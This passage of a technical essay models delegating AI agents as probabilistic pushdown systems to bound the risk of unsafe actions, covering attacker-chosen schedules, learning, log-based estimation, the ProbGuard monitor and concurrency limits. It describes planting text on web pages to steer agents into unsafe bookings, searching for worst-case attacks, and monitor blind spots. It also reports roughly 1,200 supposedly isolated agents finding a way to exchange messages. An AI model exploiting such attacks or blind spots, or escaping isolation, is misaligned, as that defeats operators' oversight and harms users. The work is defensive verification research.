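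This approach works well only if the scheduler can't keep runs going indefinitely. *Recursive Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2022) studies recursive MDPs in which runs end in a finite number of steps on average under every scheduler. It proves that even for these models, it is undecidable whether the best value exceeds a given threshold. But if we have bounds on how quickly runs end, an algorithm can approximate the value by following the model for enough steps. For example, if the controller aborts a run with probability 0.01 at every step, fewer than 1% of runs last longer than 459 steps. A finite model of the first 459 steps then gives the worst-case risk to within one percentage point, although it could be far too large to build.

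#### Hiding the stack from the scheduler

Someone who plants text on a web page in advance may not know which task will read it. A scheduler whose choices depend only on the control state and the top frame is then a reasonable model. If it also makes the same choice every time that pair recurs, there are finitely many schedulers, and the engineer can solve one pPDA for each and take the worst result. Ten choices with three options each give 59,049 pPDAs.

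Such a list leaves out attackers who choose at random. In the example with nested subtasks and a final booking, both fixed choices gave a risk of 0, but an attacker who opens a further subtask with probability 0.99 and otherwise returns causes the unsafe booking in 98% of runs, without looking at the stack. An engineer can include these attackers by treating their probabilities as additional unknowns in Tarski's procedure, which is much slower.

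The assumption may also be wrong. If a request to the calendar tool shows that the agent is trying to cancel a flight, the attacker would know which answer does more harm.

#### Treating each exit separately

In the calendar example, the attacker can make either success or failure certain, so each has a maximum probability of 1. Putting both maximums into the equations gives a risk of 10% + 2% = 12% for the booking task and 2% + 20% = 22% for the cancelling task, an average of 17%. This is a valid upper bound because, under any single scheduler, each term in the sum is at most its maximum.

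It is too high because a subtask can't return both success and failure. In a pPDA, the probabilities of the two results can be added. Gorlin and Ramakrishnan (2018) point out in *XPL* that adding the maximum probabilities is incorrect when there is a scheduler, because different schedulers may produce the two maxima. Their temporal logic, XPL, can express termination for any number of exits, but their algorithm handles only a class of formulas that includes termination with one exit and excludes the formula for two.

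The error can grow with every level of nesting. Suppose a caller returns success with probability ½ whatever its subtask returns. The separate maxima give ½ + ½ = 1 instead of ½, and the next caller starts from this inflated value. The agent still passes if the final bound is below the operator's limit, but if the bound is above it, the operator can't tell whether the agent meets the limit.

### Learning the choices from experience

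Reinforcement learning searches for a good policy by trial and error, without a list of transition probabilities. In Q-learning, a standard method, the program estimates the total future reward for each state and action. After every step, it moves the estimate towards the observed reward plus the best estimate for the next state. Q-learning doesn't work well with an unbounded stack, because the same state can need different actions depending on which callers are waiting.

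Hahn and colleagues' Recursive Q-learning represents the stack by the expected future reward after each possible exit. In the calendar example, with one unit of reward for harm, these exit values are 0.10 and 0.02 if the booking task is waiting. The algorithm computes new exit values at every call, saves the old ones on a stack and restores them at the return. The same decisions are optimal for any two stacks with the same exit values, so the learner doesn't have to distinguish between them. The choice of action depends only on the differences between exit values, so the algorithm also subtracts the smallest value from all of them.

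Hahn and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the correct values in two cases. In the first, each subtask has one exit and the learner reduces its step size at a suitable rate. In the second, subtasks can have several exits, but the environment is deterministic. Both results assume that every policy finishes in a finite number of steps on average and that the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often. Hahn and colleagues give no guarantee for random environments in which subtasks have several exits, the category that includes most agents with fallible subtasks.

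The experiments compared Recursive Q-learning with ordinary Q-learning, which treats calls and returns as normal steps, on three small problems with ten runs per method. In one problem, a computing job costs 8 units if it runs as a whole. The learner can instead split it into three parts and send each to a cheap server that crashes 40% of the time or to a more expensive, reliable one where other work may interrupt it. Recursive Q-learning quickly found the best policy, with an average cost of about 5.34, while ordinary Q-learning kept fluctuating around a worse one.

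In the second problem, the learner must escape from an infinitely deep cave whose traps can drop it to lower levels. The best policy is to cross the traps to reach climbing equipment. Recursive Q-learning found this policy, while ordinary Q-learning's policy didn't improve.

In the third problem, the learner must reach the centre of a nine-cell grid with a sequence of actions that reads the same forwards and backwards. A pushdown automaton tracks the sequence and determines the reward. A version of Recursive Q-learning that uses a neural network learned to do this, but a standard neural-network method failed.

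Hahn and colleagues call such a reward scheme a context-free reward machine. It extends reward machines, which use a finite automaton to reward behaviour over many steps. Another of their examples is a robot that must reach its target without ever emptying its battery. Charging by one unit pushes a symbol and each action pops one, so the stack's height is the battery level. The environment is finite, and only the reward needs a stack. An agent developer could similarly penalize every task that returns with a connection still open.

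If the reward is 1 for an unsafe action and 0 for everything else, the learner searches for the worst attack instead of the best policy. An attack that causes harm in 12% of runs would show that the highest risk is at least 12%, subject to sampling error. A failed search wouldn't show that the agent is safe, because a better attack might exist. An upper bound on the risk still requires one of the four methods above.

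## Where do the model and its probabilities come from?

The previous sections used invented probabilities such as 0.59, 0.40 and 0.01. To model a real agent, an engineer has to choose frame types and exits, estimate how likely each move is, and check that the pushdown assumptions hold. The nearest published experiments build only finite-state models, which have no stack.

### From logs to counts

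A frame type should group tasks that have the same probabilities for their next moves. An exit should group results that each caller treats alike. For example, if the trip planner retries after "error" but gives up after "no flight", these results need separate exits.

The log has to record every call with its frame type and every return with its exit. A program can then replay the log, pushing onto its own stack at each call and popping at each return, to recover the control state and top stack symbol at every entry. It counts how often each move occurs for each combination of state and symbol. The sample run with the train, the flight and the journey home contains five tasks, of which two split and three finish directly. After 1,000 tasks, the counts might be 590 finishes, 400 splits and 10 unsafe actions. Dividing each count by 1,000 gives the probabilities of the two-subtask agent. The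 moves of R1 and R2 need no estimates because the controller's code determines them.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents a method for fitting Markov chains to agent traces. If someone stops a run early, the method counts the moves before the interruption but no final outcome. The same rule works for a pushdown model, and leaving these runs out can hide that an agent has crossed the delegation threshold. Suppose an agent without a hazard splits 60% of its tasks, so a third of its runs never finish and the operator eventually stops them. Only 40% of tasks split in the runs that do finish, so an engineer who counts only those runs would model an agent that always finishes.

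### What a few symbols leave out

When "find the cheapest flight to London on 3 May" becomes a W, the model loses the destination, the date and anything else that makes this search harder than another. Results lose detail too, for example when "booked, but with a nine-hour stopover" becomes "success".

The symbols can be chosen by hand or automatically. In ProbGuard, experts supply yes/no conditions, such as "the stove is on", and each combination of answers is a state. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* describes each step by features such as tool type and error code, then automatically groups similar steps. This grouping saves work, but tasks that look similar may still behave differently.

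Suppose a planning task opens two booking tasks unless it first commits an unsafe action, and booking tasks never delegate. Each task has a hazard of 0.01. If an engineer uses the symbol W for both kinds of task, a third of W frames split. The model then allows booking tasks to open further tasks, and it predicts that two or more callers wait at once in 18% of runs, although the real agent never has more than one caller waiting.

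A false alarm from a model checker can reveal such a mistake, and the engineer can then give planning and booking separate symbols. Koohestani and colleagues note that a single run of a probabilistic model is usually too improbable to explain a violation, so the counterexample may have to be a set of runs.

This process corrects only errors that cause false alarms. Merging symbols can't remove traces from the model, but it can make a probability too low. In the example, the true risk of an unsafe action is 2.97%, while the merged model gives 2.91%. With a limit of 2.95%, the merged model would pass, so the engineer would have no counterexample to examine.

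### Does only the top frame matter?

A language model that reads its callers' text, as in the design by Qi and colleagues, can violate the assumption that the next move depends only on the control state and the top frame. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) provides some evidence that earlier text matters. It records whether a certain behaviour is present in each turn of a conversation. The open models in the study were generally more likely to show the behaviour when it was present in the previous turn than when it was absent.

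To test the assumption for an agent, an engineer can compare the moves of the same frame type under different callers. Suppose 332 of 738 first subtasks split (45%), but only 258 of 738 second subtasks do (35%). If the caller made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 comparisons. Comparing hundreds of pairs requires a strict threshold, because some will differ by chance.

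A clear violation of a model's assumptions may still have little effect on the result. If the original task splits with probability 0.40 and every task has a hazard of 0.01, a model with separate splitting probabilities for first and second subtasks gives a risk of 4.58%. A model that uses 0.40 for every task gives the same risk, because the two subtasks' deviations from 0.40 nearly cancel.

The test can also miss a violation that matters. Suppose half of all trips are complicated, and every task splits with probability 0.50 in those trips and 0.30 in the rest. First and second subtasks then both split about 48% of the time, because complicated trips contribute more subtasks of each kind. The test finds almost no difference between them, although the risk is 14.1% for complicated trips and 2.5% for simple ones. A single model fitted to all the frames gives a risk of 9.6%, while the true average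 is 8.3%. One hint of the violation is that only 40% of the original tasks split, compared with about 48% of subtasks.

Standard tests for Markov chains don't solve this problem if the engineer applies them to the log as a flat sequence. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* checks whether the last two states predict the next one better than the last state alone, with a penalty for the extra parameters. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) uses a similar test and also checks whether the one-step probabilities correctly predict what happens two steps later. The logs of the two-subtask agent would pass all these tests. The next entry is always c after c c w r and never c after r c w r, but these sequences differ only in their first entry, four entries back. The tests have to use the reconstructed stack, for example by checking whether the second symbol from the top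 improves the prediction.

### Adding the callers to the symbol

If the callers matter, the engineer can add a finite summary of them, like the budget level in the earlier example, to each stack symbol. For the mixture of trips, the controller could label each trip "simple" or "complicated" at the start and copy the label into every new frame.

The controller needs the label when it opens the frame, before anyone can see how much the task will delegate. A label based on the user's request may be wrong for some trips. As with the budget level, the prompt would also have to contain the summary instead of the callers' text, which may make the agent worse at its task.

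Longer summaries also need much more data. An agent with 20 task types has 400 combinations of a task and its caller, and 8,000 if the symbol also includes the caller's caller. At 738 observations per combination, these require about 300,000 and 5.9 million frames. Some combinations will be so rare that the logs contain only a few observations of them.

### How many frames are enough?

By Hoeffding's bound, ln(40)/(2ε²) independent observations are enough to estimate one probability to within ε with 95% confidence, whatever its true value. For ε = 0.05, this is 738 observations.

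Delegation magnifies the error, even though the estimate may sound precise. In the table, the observed probability of splitting is 0.40 and the hazard is known to be 0.01.

| Observed frames | Error in the splitting probability | Possible values | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.70 | 1.2% to 59.5% |
| 738 | 0.05 | 0.35 to 0.45 | 3.2% to 7.5% |
| 18,445 | 0.01 | 0.39 to 0.41 | 4.2% to 5.0% |

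Hoeffding's bound is conservative, and the usual normal approximation needs only about half as many frames for the same precision. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) uses a minimum of 20 visits per state for its Markov chain of tool calls. Twenty visits may be enough for a diagram of common behaviour, but they are far too few for a safety estimate, even with the normal approximation.

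Some transitions may not appear in the data. Cho and colleagues calculate that 693 independent traces are enough to observe all 51 transitions of one coding agent with 95% probability, if each transition appears in at least 1% of traces.

Unsafe actions are often among the rarest moves. If an engineer observes 300 independent frames without an unsafe action, the hazard could still be about 1%, because at that hazard 300 frames would contain no unsafe action 4.9% of the time. With a splitting probability of 0.40, up to 4.6% of runs could then be unsafe. Showing that the hazard is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 frames without an unsafe action.

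The pushdown model doesn't reduce the testing needed if the agent and its tasks stay the same. Suppose the agent completes 300 runs without an unsafe action. By the same reasoning, the risk per run is at most about 1%. Those runs contain about 1,500 frames, so the hazard per frame is at most 0.2%, from which the model gives the same limit of about 1% per run.

Frames from the same run may not be independent, since they share a user, a prompt and often the same web pages. If the 300 clean frames come from 60 runs, and frames in a run tend to be safe or unsafe together, the evidence is closer to 60 independent observations than to 300. The hazard could then be almost 5%. To account for this, an engineer can resample whole runs instead of single frames when calculating the uncertainty, as *Measuring the Unmeasurable* does.

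Another option is an upper bound that holds even if the uncertain events are correlated. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) calculates such bounds on the probability that an agent violates a security policy, for example when a detector of personal data sometimes fails. For the two-subtask agent, if each subtask on its own is unsafe with probability y, a split is unsafe with probability at most 2y. This gives y ≤ 0.01 + 0.40 × 2y, so y is at most 5%, only slightly above the 4.58% for independent subtasks. This simple bound still requires the same 0.40 and 0.01 for tasks at every depth, so it doesn't cover the mixture of simple and complicated trips.

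### ProbGuard

ProbGuard learns a Markov chain from an agent's traces and uses it to predict unsafe behaviour. It adds 1 to the count of every move that the domain's rules allow, so that an allowed move missing from the data doesn't get a probability of 0. While the agent runs, ProbGuard looks up or calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe, given its current state. If this probability falls below a threshold, ProbGuard can stop the agent or add a warning to the prompt.

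Wang and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the chain gives the probability of staying safe, to within a chosen error. The proof bounds the error in each move's probability, then multiplies that bound by a factor that measures how strongly such errors affect the result. The number of observations needed grows with the square of this factor. For household tasks, the factor was 1 to 481, and an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence required 530 to about 100,000 traces. For driving, the factor was at least 10 million, so they used a weaker guarantee that covers only the property in question and needs 185 to 1,016 traces.

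The experiments used 30 traces per scenario, too few to meet the conditions for either guarantee. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and present the results as a test of whether the monitor is useful with little data. They also point out that the guarantee doesn't cover errors from a bad choice of states.

The household agent used GPT-4o-mini in a ReAct loop:

| Monitor | Unsafe behaviour | Completed tasks |
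|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Adds a warning if the probability of staying safe is below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stops the agent below the same threshold | 2.60% | 10.42% |

The warnings therefore prevented about two thirds of the unsafe behaviour, with moderate drawbacks. Stopping the agent prevented more of it, but the agent then rarely finished anything.

The driving tests used Apollo, which combines neural networks with hand-written rules and has no language model. ProbGuard gave a warning before every violation in seven scenarios. With a threshold of 0.3, it warned up to 15.84 seconds ahead and raised no false alarms. The longest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, but it required a threshold of 0.7, at which ProbGuard also raised an alarm in every safe scenario.

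To handle nested tasks, ProbGuard would need traces with matched calls and returns, and a monitor that tracks the stack. The monitor could calculate the return probabilities in advance and combine those of the open frames at each step. The guarantee would need a new proof, because the theorems behind it are about finite chains. How much errors are magnified would also depend on how close the model is to the delegation threshold. With a hazard of 0.01, raising the splitting probability from 0.40 to 0.41 adds 0.4 percentage points to the risk, but raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 2 points.

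### Querying the language model directly

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, by Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, builds a Markov chain from a finite MDP of the environment rather than from logs. A program describes the current state to the language model in a prompt, parses the answer into an action, and adds the states this action can lead to. It repeats this until it has covered every state the agent can reach, then passes the chain to Storm.

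The result is exact for this setup because the language model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. All the randomness comes from the environment, whose probabilities are part of the MDP. Each prompt contains only the current state, so the model's answer can't depend on earlier events. This enforces the Markov assumption, but the results don't apply to an agent that keeps a transcript.

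Gross and colleagues tested five small open models in three simple environments. On a slippery 4 × 4 grid with holes in the ice, four of the models fell into the water with a probability of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The fifth, Mistral, never fell in, but it could reach only 4 states and so never got to the goal, which is six steps from the start. In a taxi task, three models were certain to run out of fuel and two never did. In a stock-market game, one model had a 15% risk of bankruptcy, three had none, and the analysis of the fifth exceeded the five-hour limit. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about the abilities of current leading models.

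This approach could suit a pushdown agent well. If each prompt contained only the control state, the top frame and the latest observation, the program would query the model once per combination, even though there are infinitely many stacks. It would then need a tool for pPDAs, such as PRAY or POPACheck, instead of Storm. If the model samples its answers, each combination would need many queries. For example, 60 combinations with 738 queries each would require 44,280 queries. Access to the model's token probabilities could reduce this number, but the software that Gross and colleagues used didn't provide them.

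The engineer would still need probabilities for the environment, including how often each observation occurs. Logs from real use are the more natural source for these.

### When the frequencies change

An update to the language model can change the probabilities without changing the possible moves. The comparison of four language models by Cho and colleagues suggests that the frame types and the list of moves may stay the same after an update, but the engineer should count the moves again. If the update brings the agent closer to the delegation threshold, the risk can rise sharply even though the possible traces are unchanged.

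Tools change as well. If an airline's search service starts to fail more often, the agent may open more subtasks to find alternatives. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* recommends dividing the data into periods if its tests suggest that the probabilities have changed. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of methods for validating agents, describes research that keeps collecting evidence after release. ProbGuard collects its traces before deployment and doesn't yet update them while the agent runs.

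An attacker can make the estimates wrong even if the agent and its tools stay the same. Suppose visa checks are so rare that the logs contain only 20, none with an unsafe action. The hazard of a visa check could still be as high as 14%, but this hardly affects the average risk as long as the checks stay rare. An attacker who plants a message about visa problems on a popular travel site could make the agent open a visa check in almost every run. The worst-case methods of the previous section are therefore safer than relying on past frequencies for moves that an attacker can influence.

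## What happens when several agents run at once?

A travel assistant might run one agent for flights and another for hotels at the same time. Koohestani and colleagues model such a system with a scheduler that picks one agent to act at each step. This produces a single interleaved log, and each entry also records which agent acted.

If every agent has a fixed amount of memory, the whole system is a finite-state machine whose states are combinations of the agents' states. Three agents with ten states each give the system 1,000 states. Koohestani and colleagues wrongly claim, without proof, an "analogous result" for context-free agents "under standard pushdown product constructions", provided that each agent has its own stack and the scheduler is finite-state. The standard constructions combine a stack with a finite automaton, or two stacks that always have the same height, as with visibly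 pushdown automata. But the stacks of separate agents grow and shrink independently.

### Interleaved logs

Suppose the flight agent opens n nested subtasks and then closes them, producing the log aⁿbⁿ. The hotel agent does the same with m subtasks, producing cᵐdᵐ. Each agent's set of logs is context-free, and neither agent affects the other.

The scheduler may let the flight agent open all its subtasks and then the hotel agent open all of its own, before the flight agent closes its subtasks and the hotel agent does the same. The combined log is aⁿcᵐbⁿdᵐ. No pushdown automaton accepts exactly these logs. When an automaton reaches the b's, the tokens for the c's are on top of those for the a's in its stack. It has to discard the c tokens to compare the b's with the a's, and then it can't check the d's against the c's.

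The set of all interleaved logs isn't context-free. If it were, the logs with their letters in this order would be context-free too, because a finite automaton can pick them out. The full set still isn't context-free if we include unfinished logs. Two copies of the two-subtask agent can produce the same pattern.

### Rules about a single agent

We can still check each agent separately. If we delete the hotel agent's entries from a combined log, we get a log that the flight agent could have produced alone. Conversely, the flight agent can produce any log in the combined system that it could produce alone, while the hotel agent waits. A rule such as "the flight agent never books before the user has agreed" therefore holds in the combined system if and only if it holds for the flight agent alone.

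*Reasoning About Threads Communicating via Locks* (Kahlon, Ivančić and Gupta, 2005) proves a similar result for threads that compete for locks, which reserve a resource for one thread at a time. An LTL rule about one thread can be checked on that thread alone, in time polynomial in the thread's size. The rule must not use the operator "next", because other threads can act between any two of its steps.

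Probabilities are also easy to combine if the agents are independent. Two copies of the two-subtask agent both finish safely with probability 0.954², so at least one commits an unsafe action in 9.0% of cases. With ten copies, this rises to 37%. If two agents might read the same manipulated web page, their failures may be correlated. But if each agent's own risk is still 4.58%, adding the two risks gives an upper bound of 9.2% on the probability that at least one acts unsafely.

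All of this requires agents that can't influence one another, and a developer has to enforce that separation rather than assume it. The AI evaluation organization METR (2026) reported that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had found a way to exchange messages.

### Two stacks as a Turing machine's tape

If two agents can exchange messages, their stacks can together hold the tape of a Turing machine. One agent has an open subtask for each cell to the left of the machine's head, and the other has one for the cell under the head and each cell to its right. Each subtask has type 0 or 1, depending on the symbol in its cell.

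| Machine's step | Tape, with the head's cell in parentheses | Left agent's stack, top first | Right agent's stack, top first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 0 (1) 1 | 0 1 | 1 1 |
| Write 0 and move right | 1 0 0 (1) | 0 0 1 | 1 |
| Write 0 and move left | 1 0 (0) 0 | 0 1 | 0 0 |

To write 0 and move right, the right agent closes its top frame and sends the left agent a message to open a frame of type 0. To write 0 and move left, the right agent changes its top frame to type 0. The left agent then closes its own top frame and sends that frame's type to the right agent, which opens a matching frame. An empty stack stands for blank cells, and the messages can also carry the machine's current state.

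Although there are only finitely many different messages and each agent uses its stack correctly, no algorithm can always decide whether an unsafe action is possible. If the right agent takes an unsafe action exactly when the simulated machine halts, such an algorithm would solve the halting problem.

Ramalingam (2000) proved the classical result in *Context-sensitive synchronization-sensitive analysis is undecidable*: no analysis of concurrent programs can precisely track both the call stacks and the order imposed by synchronization, even for very simple questions. As Kahlon and colleagues explain, in the proof two recursive threads must produce the same string. They can both finish only if two given context-free languages share a string, and whether they do is undecidable.

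The same argument works with a finite-state scheduler in place of messages. Suppose the scheduler lets two agents act in turn and stops the run as soon as their actions differ. Deciding whether both agents can finish is then undecidable too, so the composition claim fails even with a finite-state scheduler.

Sharing a single bit of memory can also make reachability undecidable. *On Bounded Reachability Analysis of Shared Memory Systems* (2014) shows that two parallel systems that share one bit can simulate any two-counter machine, even if each system has only one counter. Two-counter machines are as powerful as Turing machines. A counter is a stack with only one kind of symbol, so the agents wouldn't need different types of frame. The shared budget file with two possible contents, which is harmless within one agent, can therefore have this effect if two agents with unlimited stacks use it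 at the same time.

The simplest remedy is to limit every agent's stack depth, which makes the whole system finite. The system can still be large. If each of six agents has 20 possible stacks, there are 64 million combinations. Other restrictions allow unlimited depth but limit how the agents interact.

### Limiting the number of switches

In *Context-Bounded Model Checking of Concurrent Software*, Qadeer and Rehof (2005) consider only runs with at most k contexts. A context is an uninterrupted series of steps by one thread, so such a run has at most k − 1 switches. Reachability is decidable under this bound, even though a thread can take any number of steps and nest its calls to any depth within a context.

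As in saturation, the algorithm uses a finite automaton to describe all the stacks a thread might have at the end of a context. It then repeats this calculation for the next thread, once for each possible value of the shared memory at that point. The running time is polynomial in the size of the program but exponential in k. In the worst-case bound, each additional context multiplies the work by roughly the number of other threads times the number of shared values, which is a factor of 40 for five agents and ten values.

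The method also works if threads can start new ones and wait for them to finish. At most k threads can act in k contexts, so a model with k + 1 threads is enough, where the extra thread stands for all those that never act.

Many errors need only a few switches. Suppose the flight and hotel agents share a budget that covers one more booking. If the flight agent checks the budget, the hotel agent checks it and books a room, and the flight agent then books as well, they overspend after two switches. Qadeer and Rehof describe a real error that needed four switches, in a transaction manager with 10,000 lines of code. An earlier tool that could handle only two would have missed it. Any fixed bound can miss errors that need more switches, so the method is better at finding errors than at proving that there are none.

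Current designs don't generally limit the number of switches between agents. For example, Quine can run child processes in the background, and OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that some of its training and evaluation settings let models delegate work to agents that can then communicate with one another. But steps that don't affect other agents can be reordered without changing the result. If a parent starts five subagents that share nothing and waits for all of them, every run is equivalent to one with seven contexts (the parent, each subagent once, and the parent again), so an analysis limited to seven contexts would not miss any behavior.

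There doesn't seem to be an established probabilistic version. It would need assumptions about timing, because the chance that the hotel agent books after the flight agent checks but before the flight agent books depends on how fast each agent works.

### Running one task at a time

In an asynchronous program, a task can add tasks to a pool without waiting for them to finish. The program takes one task from the pool and runs it and all the subtasks it calls to completion before taking another. The tasks may share a finite amount of memory.

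Only one stack is in use at any time, and besides that the program only has to store how many tasks of each kind are in the pool. Reachability is decidable in this model, although it can require exponential memory, or doubly exponential memory if each task may be interrupted just once. The pool has to be unordered for reachability to stay decidable, because even a finite-state program can simulate a Turing machine if it has an unlimited queue.

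Parallel subagents don't satisfy this restriction because their steps interleave. If they share nothing, running them one after another gives the same results, so the model still applies. If they share even a small file, the controller has to run them one at a time, which removes the speed advantage.

The model has a probabilistic version if the tasks share no memory. The pool of tasks is then a branching process, like the population model behind the delegation threshold. With shared memory, the probabilities of a task's moves can depend on what earlier tasks did, which makes the model much harder to analyse.

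### Nested locks

Kahlon and colleagues study threads that interact only through locks. If every thread releases its locks in the reverse of the order in which it acquired them, an algorithm can decide whether two threads can be in two given states at the same time. Without this nesting, the problem is undecidable even for two threads. Threads that always acquire a new lock before releasing the old one can force each other to act in a fixed order, which has the same effect as exchanging messages.

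For nested locks, the algorithm examines each thread separately and records which locks it holds and which others it has acquired since taking each one. It then checks whether runs of two threads can occur together. Suppose the flight agent holds the lock on the user's calendar and has since used the payment card, while the hotel agent holds the lock on the card and has since used the calendar. Each situation is possible by itself, but they can't occur together, because the first requires the flight agent to have taken the calendar before the hotel agent took the card, and the second requires the opposite order.

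The records can grow exponentially with the number of locks, but Kahlon and colleagues note that programs usually hold only one lock at a time. They tested the method on Daisy, a benchmark file system of about 1,000 lines, and found race conditions, which are errors that depend on the order in which threads access shared data. For one of these, preparation took 77 seconds, and checking took about 5 seconds for one thread and about 22 for the other.

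Quine's agents can coordinate through files with arbitrary contents, so locks don't capture all the ways the agents affect each other. An analysis that considers only the locks and treats all file contents as possible may raise false alarms, but it won't miss a race condition that the real agents can produce. A controller could enforce the nesting by acquiring the locks itself and releasing them in reverse order before each subtask returns. The method determines only whether two runs can fit together, not how probable that is, and no probabilistic extension seems to be established.

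### Subagents that only return results

The restriction that best fits current designs is to let subagents communicate only by returning results. *Integer-manipulating programs with recursive parallelism* summarizes work by Bouajjani and Emmi on such programs, in which a process that holds a handle to another can wait for it to finish and read its result. Reachability is decidable if processes can pass handles only from child to parent, but undecidable if a parent can also give handles to its children, for example so that the hotel agent can wait for the flight agent's result.

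LLM-as-Code comes close to the decidable case. Qi and colleagues describe a code-review agent that starts one subagent for each changed file. The subagents work in separate contexts and return results of a fixed type. The parent program waits for all of them, removes duplicate findings and sorts the rest by severity. If a subagent fails, the program can retry it or mark the file as unreviewed without disturbing the others. Unlike OpenAI's communicating agents, this design fits the restriction as long as the subagents can't influence each other in other ways, such as by editing the same files.

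*On Probabilistic Parallel Programs with Process Creation and Synchronisation* (Kiefer and Wojtczak, 2010) models this kind of parallelism with probabilistic split-join systems, which extend pPDAs with parallel processes that can start further processes, synchronize and return values. The paper also analyses how much work, time and space such programs need.

If the two-subtask agent runs both subtasks of every split in parallel, the probability of a completely safe run stays at 95.4%, because the equation x = 0.59 + 0.40x² still applies. But the average number of unsafe actions per run rises from 0.046 to 0.05 if an unsafe action in one subtask doesn't stop the other. If the agent has no hazard and each task needs one minute of its own work, a run takes 5 minutes on average when subtasks run one after another, and about 2.4 minutes in parallel.
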